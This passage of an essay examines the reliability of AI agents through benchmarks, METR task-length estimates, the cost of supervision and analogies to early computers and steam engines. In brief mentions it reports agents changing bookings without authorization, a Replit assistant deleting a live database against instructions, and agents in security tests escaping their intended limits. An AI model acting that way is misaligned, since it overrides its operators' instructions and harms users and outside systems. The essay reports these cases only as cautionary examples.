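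The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this score and 11 others to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 problems from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service cases from another test, τ-bench. They tried each task five times.

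The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agents' tools fail. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and used another AI model to check whether the agents had broken rules, for example by changing a booking without the customer's authorization.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on the airline cases and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well when tools failed, but some did much worse when the same instruction was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

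Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability separately from accuracy, so their finding is compatible with agents failing less often than they did in 2024. In the engineers' sense, a more accurate agent is also more reliable. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10 to 90 percent, its consistency score stays at 0.64, although it fails only a ninth as often. The study shows that users still could not easily predict which attempts would fail. It predates the models released in late 2026.

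### Longer tasks and more nines

METR measures progress by the length of task that an agent can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then runs each agent several times on the same tasks. The probability of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls.

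In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to have a task length of 14.5 hours at 50 percent success and 63 minutes at 80 percent. These figures give a *β* of about 0.53. Extending the curve gives about 14 minutes at 90 percent and about nine seconds at 99 percent. METR does not publish a figure for 99 percent, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The nine-second figure therefore only illustrates how much shorter tasks must be when failures are unacceptable.

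In March METR corrected an error in its method. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the task length at which AI succeeds half the time at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original measurements showed task lengths doubling every four months.

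This rapid growth is compatible with Karpathy's march of nines. If the curve keeps its shape, *h* must grow about 94-fold, or six and a half doublings, to raise an agent's success rate on a given task from 90 to 99 percent. At four months per doubling, that takes about 26 months, and the next nine takes about 25. This is close to the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, but the calculation extends the curve well beyond what METR measured. METR expects progress at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because its 50 and 80 percent figures have risen together.

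The trend is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in those times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours.

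### How agents do on real work

Agents' results vary greatly by type of work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score at launch was 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents that help its researchers. Their jobs include checking on models during training and writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged the results.

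| Work | Result reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Freelance projects | 41.3% at least as good as a professional's |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours | 46% finished without help |
| OpenAI training-run checks | 79% successful |
| OpenAI complex inference code | 25% successful |
| Epoch AI's work | No model met the standard for an employee |
| New evaluations for METR | None useful |

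The same agents can therefore be reliable enough for one job and far too unreliable for another in the same office. METR's earlier tasks were mostly in areas where a computer can check the answer. METR warns that real work is messier, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that this makes extrapolations from METR's data badly misleading. Naam cites one that put the length of tasks the best models could complete with 80 percent success at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

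Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could distort the result a great deal, because if one request in five is impossible, no model can succeed more than 80 percent of the time, however short the tasks are.

### Many users, close supervision

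More than a billion people use AI, so it did not have to reach 99.9 percent reliability before it spread. But the number of users doesn't show how much work they trust AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, though the distinction still matters.

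OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily but supervise them closely. *Research acceleration* (2026), a company report from September, describes OpenAI researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. By then the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a model. In November, Udinmwen reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Such spending suggests that they find supervised agents very valuable.

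Supervision can also cancel the savings. In the model that Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, propose, a firm gives a task to AI only if computing, review and correction together cost less than having a person do it. For a task that takes a person one hour, the condition is

c + wv < w

where *w* is the hourly wage, *c* is the cost of computing and *v* is the number of hours spent on review and correction. If the wage is $60, computing costs $5 and review takes 15 minutes, the AI version costs $20. If review takes 55 minutes, it costs $60 and the firm saves nothing. A more reliable agent can thus increase adoption by cutting the time people spend on review, long before it can work alone.

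Esposito and Zhang found no sign in American data through early 2026 that employment was changing differently in industries more exposed to language models than in less exposed ones. Their model predicts this if firms adopt AI gradually, but the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. As with the productivity J-curve, it is hard to tell from outside whether a firm is reorganizing its work or just correcting AI's mistakes.

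### Which earlier machines does AI resemble?

When someone can check its work cheaply, AI resembles ENIAC and the early internet, whose users could rerun a calculation or resend a packet. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $40. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, saves money on average if AI succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. The average cost would be $645 at the Remote Labor Index's first score of 2.5 percent, and about $412 at 41.3 percent. But if checking costs $300, the average cost is about $672 even at 41.3 percent, so hiring the freelancer from the start would be cheaper.

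Retries are less useful when an attempt changes something permanently. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Tandem dealt with this by undoing unfinished transactions. An agent's owner can similarly keep backups or require approval before the agent deletes anything. An email or payment that the agent has already sent is harder to reverse.

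AI output that looks right but is wrong is more like faulty voltage than a power cut. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. UNIVAC's duplicate circuits stopped the machine when their results differed, but no equally simple check exists for a consultant's report. A better precedent is Lyons, which ran its payroll computer alongside the old system for months.

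An agent that recognized its own mistakes would take much less work to supervise. Suppose it does 1,000 jobs, gets 100 wrong and marks 200 as doubtful. If the doubtful jobs include 90 of the mistakes, a person can check those 200 and miss only 10 mistakes. If the agent chooses the 200 at random, the person will catch about 20 mistakes and miss 80. This is why it matters that agents have not made progress on GAIA in telling right answers from wrong ones. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system stops and asks for help instead of inventing an answer. Tandem similarly designed its hardware to stop when it detected an error.

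Copies of one AI model can also fail together, like the fuses at Pearl Street, which all melted too early. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. If a model misreads an unusual tax form, a second copy asked to check its work may make the same mistake. Newcomen engines also shared design faults, but a breakdown at one mine did not stop the engine at the next. A firm that depends on one supplier's model is more like a factory that has scrapped its own generators, because neither can end an outage by itself.

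AI companies can repair every copy at once by updating the model, which no boilermaker could do. Airlines learned how to run jet engines by using them, and AI companies can learn from their users in a similar way but release improvements much faster. But updates also make test results go out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend testing again after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. A buyer who wanted to see the predecessor complete 3,000 jobs successfully before trusting a claim of 99.9 percent reliability would have had to run about 40 a day to finish before Opus 4.6 arrived.

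The harm from a failure varies as much for AI as it did for earlier computers. Using AI to draft an email is like working on an office PC, where people could usually see a failure and start again. Using it to drive a car is closer to SAGE, where the Air Force paid for a second computer because a failure could be disastrous. Coding falls between them. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants to programmers reviewing their work, and point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

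High-pressure boilers are the better comparison when the people who choose to use AI do not suffer from its failures. Pan and colleagues describe security tests in which agents escaped their intended limits and affected real systems, so outsiders bore some of the risk. They also cite a Canadian airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A tribunal held the airline liable, which gave it a reason to care about the loss. Without such liability, rapid adoption would be as poor a sign of safety for AI as it was for steamboats.

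One version of an AI model can move between jobs more easily than a steam engine could. Engineers had to rework the pumping engine before it could drive a cotton mill well, and Corliss's factory valve gear failed on a locomotive. The same AI model can both write programs and answer customers, so one update could bring many uses above their thresholds at once, if those thresholds are close together and firms are ready to use it.
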